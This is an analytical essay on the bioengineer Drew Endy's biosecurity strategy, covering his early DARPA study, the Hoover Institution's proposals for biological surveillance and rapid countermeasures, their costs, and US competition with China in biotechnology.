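# Drew Endy on biosecurity, the bioeconomy and national competitiveness

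## Who Drew Endy is and how he came to advise on biosecurity

Drew Endy is a bioengineer at Stanford University and a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute on its campus. He was among the early leaders of synthetic biology, and for more than twenty years he has argued that a country protects itself against biological threats mainly by becoming good at biotechnology, and only partly through prohibitions. He now makes that argument to the US Congress, where it has become linked to competition between the United States and China.

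Synthetic biology is a field of engineering that aims to make designing and building living systems routine. Scientists have moved genes between organisms since the 1970s, but each new project still tends to be its own research problem. Synthetic biologists want genetic parts that behave predictably, so that someone can design an organism on a computer, order the DNA and expect the result to work. In Stanford Medicine's *How synthetic biology could save us*, Endy says the field should "make the making of things" easier. These things belong to the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that uses biotechnology to make goods and services, including foods, fuels, materials and medicines. In *Measures for Victory*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Endy (2026) cited an estimate that the bioeconomy's present size is $4 trillion worldwide, with about $1 trillion of that in the United States.

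Endy uses "biosecurity" broadly, to mean protection against biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. One of two broad ways to pursue it is to build capacity, meaning the people, tools, factories and institutions that let a country detect and respond to biological threats and make biological products. For instance, researchers at Imperial College London are engineering yeast to produce virus-like particles, which are protein shells that provoke an immune response but carry none of the virus's genetic material. The aim is to make vaccines more cheaply and efficiently, as Polizzi explains in *Harnessing synthetic biology for the future of biosecurity*.

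The other way is restriction, through rules that stop or limit research, materials, suppliers or access. One example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders for dangerous sequences and vet the customers who place them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening began in the United States as a voluntary industry practice and moved towards executive action and legislation. Many proposals combine the two approaches. The Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers DNA screening and laboratory regulation under prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience. Endy also combines the two, but he has put far more weight on capacity from the start.

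### The 2003 study for DARPA

In 2003, while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Endy chaired a study of synthetic biology for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The study, which finished that October, was unclassified but never appeared in print. Endy later released its material on risk himself as *Strategy for Biological Risk & Security*.

The paper starts from the problem that people's ability to alter organisms was improving faster than their ability to detect, understand and respond to a new agent. Endy compared American preparations to the Maginot Line, the fixed French fortifications that failed in 1940. The fixed assets he listed included an antibiotic, vaccines against smallpox and anthrax, and a test for SARS, each aimed at a known threat. Such a stockpile may be adequate while new diseases emerge slowly, but Endy expected engineered threats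 to be more numerous and to arrive faster. He therefore proposed building general capabilities and judging them by the number of days needed for each of three tasks: detecting a new agent, understanding it and delivering a response.

Endy argued against relying on restriction mainly on two grounds. He held that nobody could control the spread of the tools and information for manipulating biology, and that ineffective bans on basic tools would sacrifice too much medicine and knowledge. He openly presented these as assumptions and did not defend them at length. If they hold, defence depends on speed, because an attacker might spend years preparing an agent that defenders must answer within weeks. Biological engineering would then help the defence directly, since laboratories could make the DNA for a vaccine within 24 hours, keep standard vaccine components in store and call on engineers trained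 to analyse an unfamiliar organism. Endy compared this approach to computer networks, whose users all have some means of spotting an attack and repairing the damage. He added that such distributed security works only if most users have a stake in keeping the network running.

He conceded that people could use the tools for a rapid response to build the threat itself. He proposed reducing the number who would want to do so through professional training, codes of ethics, legal penalties and social stigma. He also suggested that registries of standard biological parts could refuse to renew contracts with DNA suppliers that would not give assurances about known threat agents. Customers, rather than the law, would enforce this restriction.

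Endy's 2003 text already contains much of what he proposed two decades later: early detection as a permanent task, fast vaccines, general capability in place of fixed stockpiles, and some pressure on DNA suppliers. It covers the harm bans would do to health and knowledge, but does not discuss economic rivalry or mention China.

By Endy's account, the study backfired. He recalled in 2020 that he had briefed DARPA's director in October 2003 and recommended that the government openly advance DNA synthesis, so that some people could specialise in designing DNA and others in making it. The anthrax letters had been sent two years earlier, and officials saw the proposal mainly as a new political and public health liability. He said the briefing helped to cancel public funding for better DNA synthesis. Endy (2025) wrote in *Funding Biotechnology's Foundations to Fuel Private Sector Innovations*,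 his testimony to a House committee, that he had argued for such work for 22 years and still knew of no sustained federal effort.

### iGEM and open-source biology

Around the time of the DARPA study, Endy helped to start the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams engineer organisms. The teams use a shared, open collection of genetic parts and add their own to it each year. According to the White House's *Champions of Change*, more than 10,000 students had taken part by June 2013, when the Obama administration honoured Endy for his open-source work.

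Sharing parts on that scale needs legal as well as technical arrangements. The BioBricks Foundation's *Programs History* dates the charity's founding to May 2006. Endy was a founder and later its president. In October 2009 the foundation released the BioBrick Public Agreement, a standard contract for making genetic parts available to others, for comment. The company Ginkgo Bioworks contributed the first part under it in June 2011. In 2015 the foundation began work on a "bionet", a network for exchanging biological materials and designs, and Endy still uses the term.

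Endy's reasons for openness are partly political. He told Stanford Medicine that access to bioengineering can protect people against exploitation and monopoly, much as Thomas Jefferson thought access to land protected citizens, because someone who can provide for himself can walk away from an oppressor. The security case for openness is harder to make, since a library open to everyone is also open to people who mean harm. The 2003 paper addressed this risk through training and professional norms, and iGEM is an attempt to give such training to thousands of newcomers.

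### Government and WHO committees

Endy has also worked inside institutions that exist to limit risky biology. He served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research open to misuse. He also belongs to the World Health Organization's advisory committee on research with variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The WHO convened that committee in 1999, and its remit covers all research with live variola virus, safety and security inspections at the two repositories that hold it, and the release of its DNA to other researchers under specific rules. Endy was a member in 2020 and still listed the role in July 2026. His membership in a body with such strict oversight is some evidence that he never objected to restriction in general. Controlling two known repositories is very different from controlling a technique that laboratories all over the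 world already use.

In 2020 Endy served on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, "briefly" according to his Hoover Institution biography. That undated biography lists task forces at the OECD and the Defense Science Board as current appointments. In his Senate testimony of July 2026, he mentions neither task force but names an Energy Department subcommittee on the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science.

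### The threat as he described it in 2020

The fullest record of Endy's thinking before the Hoover reports is a long interview in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. An attack meant to spread fear with a handful of casualties looked "pretty straightforward" to him, but he thought mass killing would be far harder because it would take a weaponised agent and a delivery system built to work together. He gave three reasons why terrorists had so rarely used biology: a moral inhibition that most people share, ignorance of biology among those without that inhibition, and the need for tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that is learned through something like apprenticeship and cannot be got from a published recipe.

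The cost of materials no longer offered much protection. When Endy began teaching in 2003, synthetic DNA cost $4 a letter; by 2020 it cost between one and ten cents. The DNA for a virus with a genome of about 30,000 letters had therefore fallen in price from around $120,000 to between $300 and $3,000. Early in the pandemic, a Swiss laboratory took the genome sequence that Chinese scientists had put online and made infectious virus from it in under a month, without receiving a sample. A team of three in Alberta had earlier built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. Endy pointed out that this team was the best in the world at such work, so the episode is better evidence that the materials are cheap than that the skills are easy to acquire.

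When the interviewers asked how likely it was that someone would misuse an amateur laboratory, Endy refused to guess, saying nobody could answer without knowing how malicious intent is distributed across the population. That is fair, but if the number of would-be attackers is unknown, nobody can be confident that giving everyone the tools is safe.

The interviewers then argued for slowing down. Endy replied that natural pandemics would continue and that other countries would carry on without the United States. Given the choice, he would rather "floor it", though he admitted that the risk would rise until knowledge caught up. He thought the country had roughly until 2030. He complained that the official National Biodefense Strategy listed tactics but didn't define victory. He proposed defining it as making infectious disease obsolete, and offered a three-part plan: learn to build a living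 cell from scratch, build the bionet, and secure it. He did not show that these steps would make infectious disease obsolete, and building a working cell would fall far short of that goal.

Endy suggested that an attacker has less reason to target a country that visibly copes with outbreaks, and that weak public health may invite attack. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it visibly likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment. He also raised a serious objection to building biodefence capacity. After 2001 the United States increased civilian biodefence spending to about $10 billion a year and built high-containment laboratories. A government that distrusted Washington could have read this as preparation for biological weapons and responded in kind.

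Endy had co-written a 2007 report on governing synthetic genomics. He now judged that the federal DNA screening guidelines had shielded a young industry from political attack while doing "almost nothing" to protect the nation from biological attack. He compared DNA synthesis to a printing press and wanted responsibility spread among its users, as it is for speech, with central oversight in reserve. He worried most about screening being the only activity in the name of biosecurity.

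### From Stanford to Washington

Endy leads the Hoover Institution's Bio-Strategies and Leadership programme, which focuses on competitiveness, security, flourishing and freedom. Several of its fellows have worked in government, which helps explain its access. According to the programme's team page, Mike Kuiken was national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, Joshua Hodges held the same post under the Republican House speaker Mike Johnson, and Kenneth Bernard directed biodefence policy in George W. Bush's White House.

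In December 2024 the programme published *Securing Our Nation's Biotic Future*, a collective document of ten recommendations that names Endy as one of five contacts. It calls for biotechnology's contribution to the US economy to grow tenfold within fifteen years. On security, it proposes a national biodefence institute and BIOINT, a standing biological intelligence programme that would watch for threats at the molecular level. It also asks for tax-free "biobonds" to finance factories, and for public "labraries" where anyone could learn to practise biotechnology, an idea that comes from the open-source years.

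In February 2025 Endy testified on China to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and in June he testified to the House science committee. On 6 October the programme launched its first major report, *Biosecurity Really*, at an event called *A Strategy for Biosecurity Victory*. In early November he took the report to Washington, where he had about a dozen meetings over two days with members of Congress, their staff and administration officials. The trip also included a half-day "boot camp" for 20 congressional staff from both parties, according to the Hoover Institution. On 2 December he spoke at the public launch of the Congressional Biotechnology Caucus, a group of roughly 40 members from both parties. His programme is a founding member of the caucus's advisory coalition.

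These reports come from Hoover itself, and they show that Endy was present, not that anyone acted on his advice. The best test of that is his repeated proposal for a biological measurement laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. The laboratory was among the ten recommendations of December 2024, and Endy asked for it again at both hearings in 2025. The US-China commission made it the fourth of its leading recommendations to Congress that November, and in May 2026 House members of both parties introduced a bill on the subject. On 21 July 2026 Endy told the Senate subcommittee that he was asking a third time, because the laboratory still did not exist.

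The idea has spread, but the commission is not quite an independent judge of it. Kuiken is its vice chair and was a contact for the 2024 document, and Hodges is one of its commissioners. The House bill is better evidence of wider support.

Endy has also returned to building institutions, and by July 2026 he had co-founded Biotic, a charity that aims to develop the foundations of bioengineering and make them available to all. He told the Hoover Institution that the time was right because Kate Adamala's laboratory had used chemically defined molecules to assemble a simple cell that grows and divides. That result brings the first part of his 2020 plan much closer.

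The Hoover Institution (2026) reports that speakers and attendees at the programme's first Bio-Leadership Summit, in April 2026, kept returning to the idea that the best way to secure biology is to lead in it. Endy was more guarded ten months earlier, when he wrote to the House committee that leading in biotechnology and growing the bioeconomy are "necessary but insufficient" for securing biology.

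## How stronger biotechnology is meant to produce security

*Biosecurity Really* (Endy, Moront and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on the forecast that most people in most places will eventually be able to make nearly any toxin or pathogen. Almost nobody will want to, but some people will, and rules on access do little about someone who already has the tools. The Hoover Institution's press release therefore rejected strategies that "only seek to limit access to powerful tools". Endy and his colleagues still want strict limits on research with the most dangerous pathogens.

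The forecast has no date. Falling DNA prices support it, but the need for laboratory skill, which Endy stressed in 2020, counts against it for now. If that skill stays scarce for another twenty years, controls on access will remain useful for about that long.

The Hoover Institution authors next draw an analogy with software. "Securing software requires software," they write, and they conclude that securing biology will require biotechnology. Much of this is plainly right, since nobody can identify a new virus without reading its genetic material. But a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight and restore lost files from a copy, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and people have to agree to take it. Some good defences, such as air filters, are not biotechnology. The analogy shows that a country needs biotechnology to defend itself,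 but not how much safer biotechnology will make it.

### Deterring some attackers and withstanding the rest

The authors want the United States to deter rational attackers by denial, convincing them that an attack would fail. Some attackers will not make that calculation, so the authors also want the country to be resilient enough that an attack has little effect. The same early warning and medicines would serve both purposes. Similarly, in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose*, Tony Blair and William Hague urge the UK and Europe to develop their own biosecurity capabilities to deter attacks.

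Deterrence by denial depends on attackers believing that an attack would fail, so they must be able to see the defence. In his July 2026 testimony, Endy suggested publicly comparing which country can best keep life running normally in the next pandemic, with the lowest costs and casualty rates. The United States did badly in the last such test, facing COVID-19 with mask shortages and inaccurate test kits.

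Denial also works best against someone who wants to infect large numbers of people. The Hoover Institution authors describe other possibilities, including a government poisoning a political opponent or faking the digital evidence of an attack when no virus exists. Fast vaccines would prevent neither. Toxins are particularly difficult because they don't spread from person to person, which leaves less time for a warning to help anyone. The authors concede this limit, but say that having to worry "only" about threats such as botulinum in milk would be an improvement on the present.

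### Detecting an outbreak early

SARS-CoV-2 may have circulated for two months before anyone identified the first human cases in Wuhan. BIOINT is meant to find the next pathogen before people have symptoms.

Its main method would be untargeted metagenomic sequencing. An ordinary test looks for a pathogen its designers chose in advance. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, air or blood, and software searches the results for known dangers and anything unusual. It could therefore detect an engineered virus that no one has catalogued. This used to be too expensive, but the price of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to about $600 in 2022.

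Parts of the system already exist. According to the Hoover Institution report, the federal wastewater network monitors infections such as COVID and influenza among about half the US population, and another programme tests the toilets of international aircraft. A group called the Nucleic Acid Observatory is developing ways to find pathogens that conventional systems may miss. BioWatch, an older federal detection programme, still relies on technology from the 1980s.

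Sequencing can miss an infection that leaves little DNA behind, so the proposal also includes antibody data. Patients having routine blood tests could choose to give a small part of the sample to an anonymous pool, and laboratories would check which pathogens they had been exposed to. Antibodies take time to form, so this would be better at revealing an outbreak that had spread undetected than at catching the first case. Living sensors, such as plants or microbes that change visibly when exposed to a pathogen, are a much more distant idea, scheduled for 2040 if the country needs them at all.

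The main thing missing is an organisation to run all this. The proposal is to organise BIOINT within a thousand days, by mid-2028. In February 2026 The Republic of Agora (2026) reposted a report that still recommended that Congress create a biological threat intelligence unit and put one agency in charge of combining federal surveillance data.

### Vaccines, tests and medicines

The first COVID vaccines took nearly a year to reach the public. Many health organisations now aim for a hundred days, but "we are not there yet", according to the Hoover Institution publication. Messenger RNA has made the design stage quick, so most of the remaining delay is in trials, manufacture and delivery.

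Cell-free production could make vaccines easier to deliver. Technicians extract the protein-making machinery from cells and freeze-dry it. Adding water later restarts it. Vaccines made this way would not need refrigeration. That matters in a country like Sierra Leone, which reportedly had only one freezer cold enough for Pfizer's COVID vaccine and was already using it for an Ebola vaccine. By one cited estimate, removing the need for cold storage could raise vaccine coverage worldwide two- to threefold. One company has begun clinical trials. The gain would be smaller in the United States, where freezers are common.

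Household diagnostics are closer. The standard laboratory method, PCR, copies a pathogen's DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling the sample, which requires an expensive machine. A newer method called LAMP works at one temperature and can use freeze-dried ingredients, and researchers have used it to detect many pathogens. Paper tests that change colour, like a pregnancy test, are cheaper still. Such tests could prevent a repeat of early 2020, when faulty ingredients gave one US test an error rate of 33%. Each test has to be designed for a particular pathogen, so sequencing would have to find a new pathogen before a test for it could be made.

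Local manufacture is the most unevenly developed of these proposals. Engineered yeast can already brew some medicines by the tonne. DARPA has funded miniature production systems that can, within hours, make proteins for treating radiation exposure. The "personal biomaker", a kitchen appliance that would make whatever medicine a household needed, is still only an idea. Endy discloses in his testimony that his wife, Christina Smolke, co-founded and runs Antheia, a company that brews ingredients for essential medicines.

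### Permanent institutions and cleaner air

Companies have little reason to keep making medical countermeasures between emergencies, because almost nobody buys them then. The proposed solution is a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid for COVID vaccine development and manufacturing in 2020. It would keep factories and contracts ready between crises, much as the armed forces keep equipment ready between wars.

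A National Biosecurity Institute would direct the technical work, set priorities across the government and run joint programmes with staff from existing agencies. That authority would be useful because biodefence responsibilities are spread over fifteen federal departments and nine independent agencies. Under the Hoover Institution proposal, the institute would work in the open as far as possible, partly to promote trust between countries. This partly answers Endy's 2020 objection that a rival could mistake biodefence for a weapons programme. The proposal also includes separate offices to coordinate and regulate biotechnology, so it could add to the bureaucracy it is supposed to simplify.

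Cleaning indoor air is the simplest part. American cities began treating their water with chlorine in 1908, but the country has no enforceable federal limit on airborne pathogens. Better ventilation and filters already work. The paper also describes far-UVC as promising, since recent research suggests this kind of ultraviolet light can destroy viruses in occupied rooms without harming people. None of these measures requires identifying the pathogen first.

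### Why the defence is partly distributed

Endy compared biological defence to a computer network in 2003, and the 2025 Hoover Institution version of the comparison gives central coordination a larger role. It describes living things as an existing open network in which organisms move about and exchange genetic information, and to which people can now add sequences of their own. Computer security needs central teams to track threats and coordinate repairs, but it also needs individual users who can recognise a problem and act on it. The 2025 version proposes the same combination for biology, with BIOINT and the institute at the centre and with tests and production close to the people who need them.

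A distributed system can keep working when one factory or agency fails. The authors also think people will trust it only if they have used it. Labraries, community laboratories run by certified staff, would give them that experience and provide education, diagnostics and early warning. The target is a dozen in every state within a thousand days, or about 600 in all, and several dozen per state by 2030.

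The authors go further and suggest that families might one day make their own vaccines at home, as they would a Thanksgiving dinner. People who fear that vaccines contain tracking chips would know that theirs did not, because they had made them themselves. That might persuade a few people, but most doubts about vaccines concern safety, and home-made vaccines would be as safe as factory-made ones only with very good measurement tools. The authors acknowledge that the idea depends on such tools and on much wider knowledge of biology.

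### Costs and benefits

The programme is projected to cost the federal government no more than $40 billion a year and produce benefits of up to $1 trillion a year. At those limits, each dollar spent would return $25, and the programme would break even if it delivered 4% of the claimed benefit.

The Hoover Institution report gives the trillion-dollar figure three times, never with a footnote. The first two times, it is the saving from making natural infectious disease obsolete or helping to eliminate it. In the closing chapter, it becomes the return on the whole programme. The figure is therefore mainly the value of ending ordinary disease, the plan's most ambitious outcome, and it includes no separate estimate for attacks prevented. Four months earlier, Endy had told a House committee that the saving would be "hundreds of billions". The two figures can be reconciled, but neither comes with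 a calculation.

Leader's Edge's *Moving Backward on Biodefense* (2025) puts the economic damage from COVID-19 in the United States at $14 trillion by the end of 2023. One such pandemic every 14 years would average $1 trillion a year, and one a century would average $140 billion. Smaller outbreaks add little. The American burden of H1N1 influenza and West Nile virus was about $253 billion between 2000 and 2022, or $11 billion a year, according to figures in CIDRAP's *Pandemic pathogens, dengue, cholera were world's largest emerging infectious disease burdens*. Those figures leave out everyday infections, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* puts the cost of seasonal flu for all of Europe at only €6–14 billion a year. Reaching $1 trillion a year probably requires assuming frequent major pandemics or putting a high monetary value on every life saved.

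An analysis in Fortune (2022) found that each dollar spent on preparedness returns $9 to $15. At that rate, $40 billion would return $360–600 billion, which fits Endy's earlier figure better than the later one. The comparison is loose, because the spending in that analysis starts at $511 billion and includes hospital capacity.

The authors also don't say whether the $40 billion is a total or an addition to current spending. They cite an estimate that the government spent nearly $28 billion on biodefence in fiscal 2023, under a broad definition that includes public health. A total of $40 billion would be an increase of about $12 billion, or 43%, while an extra $40 billion would bring spending to about $68 billion, almost two and a half times the 2023 level. They compare their figure with the $95 billion a year that the country expects to spend on its nuclear arsenal, which suggests a total.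 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, so the starting point has hardly changed.

The $40 billion covers only federal costs, and building owners would presumably pay for much of any new air standard. Still, the case for spending more holds even if the estimates are far off. If complete success were worth $200 billion a year instead of a trillion, the plan would pay for itself by achieving a fifth of that success.

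### Whether the defence would arrive in time

An attacker with one working agent can succeed unless the defender has a warning, a treatment, a factory and a cooperative public, all in time. The paper says that "stabilizing actions such as BIOINT must happen first". Its most urgent measures are due by mid-2028 and the next set by 2030, but it gives no date for when pathogens will become easy to make, so there is no way to tell whether those deadlines are early enough. Washington has also been slow to act, as the long wait for the NIST measurement laboratory shows.

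Spreading biotechnology could also help attackers, and Endy does not deny it. He told the House committee that economic growth in this field would drive "ever wider proliferation of biological tools and capacities". A year later he told senators that a brewing process for medicine "can be reprogrammed to make energetics", meaning explosives and propellants. He offered this as an example of the technology's versatility, but it also shows how attackers could use it.

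His defence, as in 2003, is that the tools will spread anyway. That is persuasive for techniques that laboratories around the world already have, but weaker for labraries and home biomakers, whose purpose is to reach people who would otherwise lack the tools. In a video for the Hoover Institution, Endy (2025) presents modern biodefence and wider access to biotechnology education, tools and capital as parts of one programme, but they can be separated. Cheap DNA synthesis and programmable production help an attacker a good deal more than air filters, wastewater sequencing and home tests, which offer almost no help.

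If wider access raised the yearly chance of a COVID-sized disaster by 0.3 percentage points, the expected loss would rise by about $42 billion a year, slightly more than the programme's entire budget. The paper's comparison of costs and benefits does not include this added loss.

Artificial intelligence could shift the balance towards attackers or defenders. The Hoover Institution authors ask whether it is easier to prompt a language model to design a new harmful molecule or to use AI to detect one nobody has seen before. They leave the question open and want the proposed regulatory office to take it up on its first day. AI favours defenders as long as detection stays easier, but attackers gain a dangerous edge if designing threats becomes just as easy.

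The evidence they cite from 2025 suggests that AI can both increase biological threats and help defend against them. A RAND working paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey concluded that current AI models increase the risk of biological weapons, and Time ran a story headlined "AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab". But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was also using AI to redesign antibodies that new virus variants had escaped. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (Pannu, 2025), given at a House subcommittee hearing on AI and biosecurity that December, began with what AI could do for health. Models have become much more capable in 2026, which helps both attackers and defenders.

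None of this directly compares attack with defence, and the authors address only part of the problem. Someone who has designed a molecule still has to make and deliver it, so AI that helps a novice through laboratory work may be more dangerous than AI that invents new toxins. Defenders don't always need to know what a sequence does, because one that suddenly becomes common in a city's wastewater is suspicious whatever its function.

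### Esvelt's alternative

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, orders the priorities differently in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), which the Hoover authors cite. His forecast is much the same, that thousands of people could become able to release new pandemics, but he puts delay first. He would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge through a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses, along with DNA screening and legal liability for catastrophes. Detection would rely on untargeted sequencing, as in BIOINT. For defence he relies mainly on physical barriers, such as protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal light in buildings. He doubts that vaccines would be fast enough, because an attacker could release several viruses in several cities at once.

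The two plans have much in common, including far-UVC light and tight control of research on pandemic pathogens. They differ over what to do while the barriers are being built. By Esvelt's reasoning, every year of delay is valuable, and giving many more people the skills and tools of biotechnology could shorten that delay. According to the Hoover plan, a country that "rides the brakes" on biotechnology would fall behind in the technology it needs for its own defence.

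Endy has partly replied. "Yes, we have to buy time by minding existing (biosecurity) risks," he said in the Hoover Institution's press release, and added that the threats themselves were fundamentally changing. He accepts the need to buy time but does not think it is enough. His reply does not answer Esvelt's doubt about vaccines. Even if a vaccine took only a hundred days, several viruses would have more than three months to spread. Clean air would work from the first day, but the authors want an economic study before the government sets any standard for it.

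## Competition with China and the case for American leadership

The defences in *Biosecurity Really* don't require a country to lead the world in biotechnology, but Endy also wants the United States to lead. He explained why in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 6 February 2025. In *Strange Competition*, Endy (2025) wrote that arguing over whether China was already ahead "risks missing the point". In his view, China at least matched the United States in key parts of education, research, entrepreneurship and manufacturing, and had better organisation and tremendous momentum. The title alludes to *Strange Defeat*, the historian Marc Bloch's account of the fall of France in 1940, a defeat that Endy had also invoked in 2003 when he referred to the Maginot Line.

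### The evidence that China is catching up

Endy's evidence on education came from iGEM, the student competition he helped to start. About half of the 400-plus teams in 2024 were based in China, while American participation had levelled off at around 50 teams in 2012. No American team had won since William & Mary's in 2015. Endy cites no source for the Chinese share, but he sat on the iGEM Foundation's board and was well placed to know it. The share measures participation and is weaker evidence of which country's students are best, since the 2024 champions were German. In July 2026 Endy told senators that most of the students now came from China, and that some Americans travelled there to find a team.

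Endy testified that scientists in China publish more than 60% of high-impact papers in synthetic biology. He gave no footnote for that figure. It may come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's technology tracker, which he cites just before it and which counts the most-cited tenth of papers as high-impact. Citations show how much notice a paper gets from other scientists, which is only a rough guide to what a country can build. Synthetic biology is also a small part of the life sciences, in which Endy still called the United States a world leader. In a June 2026 survey he cited to the Senate, US-based leaders in industry and academia rated the United States and China equal on biomedical discovery.

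The indicator for entrepreneurship is better sourced. Endy quoted the health news site STAT, which reported that more than a third of the drug molecules pharmaceutical companies bought in 2024 came from China, up from zero four years earlier. This figure covers only candidates bought from other firms, and most candidates never reach patients. The trend has continued. In Senate testimony, Endy put China's share of the industry's licensing spending in 2025 at one-third, and Li (2026), in *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny*, reported surging deals that July. China also passed the United States in total clinical trials in 2020 and in trials of novel medicines in 2023.

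Endy testified that China "reportedly" makes 90% of the raw ingredients for antibiotics. This figure matters most for security but has the weakest support. He gave no source and did not say whether he meant the world's supply or America's. The figure also doesn't show how quickly other producers could replace China's output. His 2026 testimony doesn't update it. That testimony does mention an analysis suggesting that China will soon bring more new industrial biomanufacturing capacity into use than all other countries combined, but the analysis is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet check it.

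Endy attributes China's rise to an "all-of-nation" effort. In 2012 China adopted a twenty-year roadmap for synthetic biology that British and American experts had helped write, with Endy leading the American delegation. That year, US funding agencies, worried about public hostility to the phrase "synthetic biology", narrowed their focus to "engineering biology", and he says support for education and research went into a "mini ice age". This explanation may fit synthetic biology better than medicines. According to the title of the Stanford brief that Endy cites for the clinical trial figures, industrial policy had little to do with China's success in drugs.

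### Dependence on Chinese suppliers and the Biosecure Act

Endy's own laboratory buys DNA and sequencing services from Chinese companies. It orders most of its DNA from American companies, but Genscript, a Chinese company, has been its most reliable supplier of genes that are hard to build. The laboratory also hired Novogene in Beijing to prepare and sequence RNA for a study of how a skin microbe's genes might respond to changes in blood sugar. Novogene offered the best service available, and the work helped a student earn her doctorate.

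Losing either supplier would presumably delay the laboratory's work and cost it some money. WuXi AppTec would be much harder for the drug industry to replace, because its contract services cover everything from discovery and safety testing to manufacturing. Its American clients paid it $4.6 billion in 2025, or 72% of its revenue, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). Endy asked the commission to imagine the American information technology sector depending completely on Chinese cloud servers. He also reported the concern that data from contract work could be used for other purposes in China.

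Congress tried to reduce this dependence with the Biosecure Act. The 2024 bill named five companies, including WuXi AppTec and the sequencing company BGI, and stalled in the Senate, partly because American industry objected. President Trump signed a revised version on 18 December 2025. Baker McKenzie (2026) explain that the new law bars federal agencies from contracting with a business that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract. The law also restricts grants. Ropes & Gray (2026) note that it no longer names any company. In one route to designation, the White House budget office identifies companies involved in biotechnology from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

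Goodwin (2025) writes that the budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025), officials then have 180 days to issue guidance and another year to rewrite the procurement rules, and the ban on companies from the Pentagon list begins 60 days after that. If officials use all the time allowed, the ban will begin in August 2028.

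WuXi AppTec may escape it. The Pentagon put the company on its list in June 2026, a federal judge blocked the listing in August after the company sued, and the Pentagon removed the company in November. The Pentagon can list the company again if it explains its evidence accurately (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction*, 2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* that even while the listing stood, analysts expected Chinese firms' lower costs to matter more to drug makers than the listing. Endy described the 2024 bill without endorsing it, and none of his eight recommendations to the commission would restrict a Chinese supplier.

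### What first place would add to security

Endy links leadership to security through the supply of medicines, the standards other countries adopt, the deterrence of attackers and the ability to understand unfamiliar threats. Some of these require only competence, not leadership, and his account of competition helps show which. In what he calls converging competitions, a country that falls behind can catch up later. In diverging ones, early leads compound. In winner-take-all competitions, everyone ends up building on the winner's solution. He told the Senate that much of biotechnology's application layer is converging, since losing the race to develop one drug means losing only that drug, and later entrants often beat the pioneer.

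A secure supply of medicines mostly requires competence, with working factories in the United States or friendly countries and enough stock to cover a disruption. Endy told the commission that Chinese companies are skilled at making money from low-value bioproducts, which suggests that better American research would not by itself bring antibiotic production home. He argues that new bio-based methods could leapfrog the existing factories and make domestic production practical. They might, but long-term purchase contracts could also sustain factories that use older methods.

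Deterrence by denial also depends on how well a defence works, so a country with the second-best vaccines and wastewater monitoring in the world could still make an attack fail. Defenders do need to be near the frontier of research to recognise an unfamiliar threat, and being first would help against a hostile government working in secret. But being near the frontier is enough when research is published, as it was when Chinese scientists described their work on mirror-image molecules in *Science*, where American scientists could read it.

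The best argument for American leadership in biotechnology is about standards. Endy told the House science committee in June 2025 that most of the world will eventually adopt someone's biotechnology "stack", meaning the content, capacities and policies that make working with biology routine. A country whose tools everyone uses could build safety checks into them and would have more say over the rules. His examples are the UNIX operating system and TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet. Both were American, but TCP/IP is free for anyone to use, and China built an enormous internet industry on it. An open standard gives its inventor a head start and some influence, but little power to cut anyone off. Since Endy wants publicly funded American tools to be free, they would give Washington limited leverage, and an open Chinese standard would give Beijing little. A closed Chinese standard,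 with cells or genetic parts that only Chinese companies could supply, would be a real danger.

Endy also believes that a lead in the underlying tools compounds, because scientists make many of those tools from biology itself. He cited a Shanghai team that used engineered DNA as a scaffold on which enzymes build more DNA, with a claimed potential improvement of 10,000-fold in density and cost. Better DNA would help researchers make better tools. But he also called the United States the undisputed leader in synthetic biology research from 2003 to 2013, and said that Chinese researchers were matching its high-impact output by 2017. If early leads compounded strongly, China could hardly have caught up in four years. Endy could reply that Washington neglected its lead and that China gained from starting afresh with modern institutes. That is plausible, but it also means that a country that falls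 behind can recover.

### Changing what public money pays for

Endy told the commission that US public funding for biotechnology research is "grossly misallocated", because most of it goes to immediate applications. He estimates that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more than $1 billion a year, directly and indirectly, on building the DNA its researchers need, and at most a few percent of that amount on finding better ways to build DNA. He wants public money to go to risky foundational research and private money to turn the results into products. Companies have tried to develop the basic tools themselves, but he says most take too long to make money from them.

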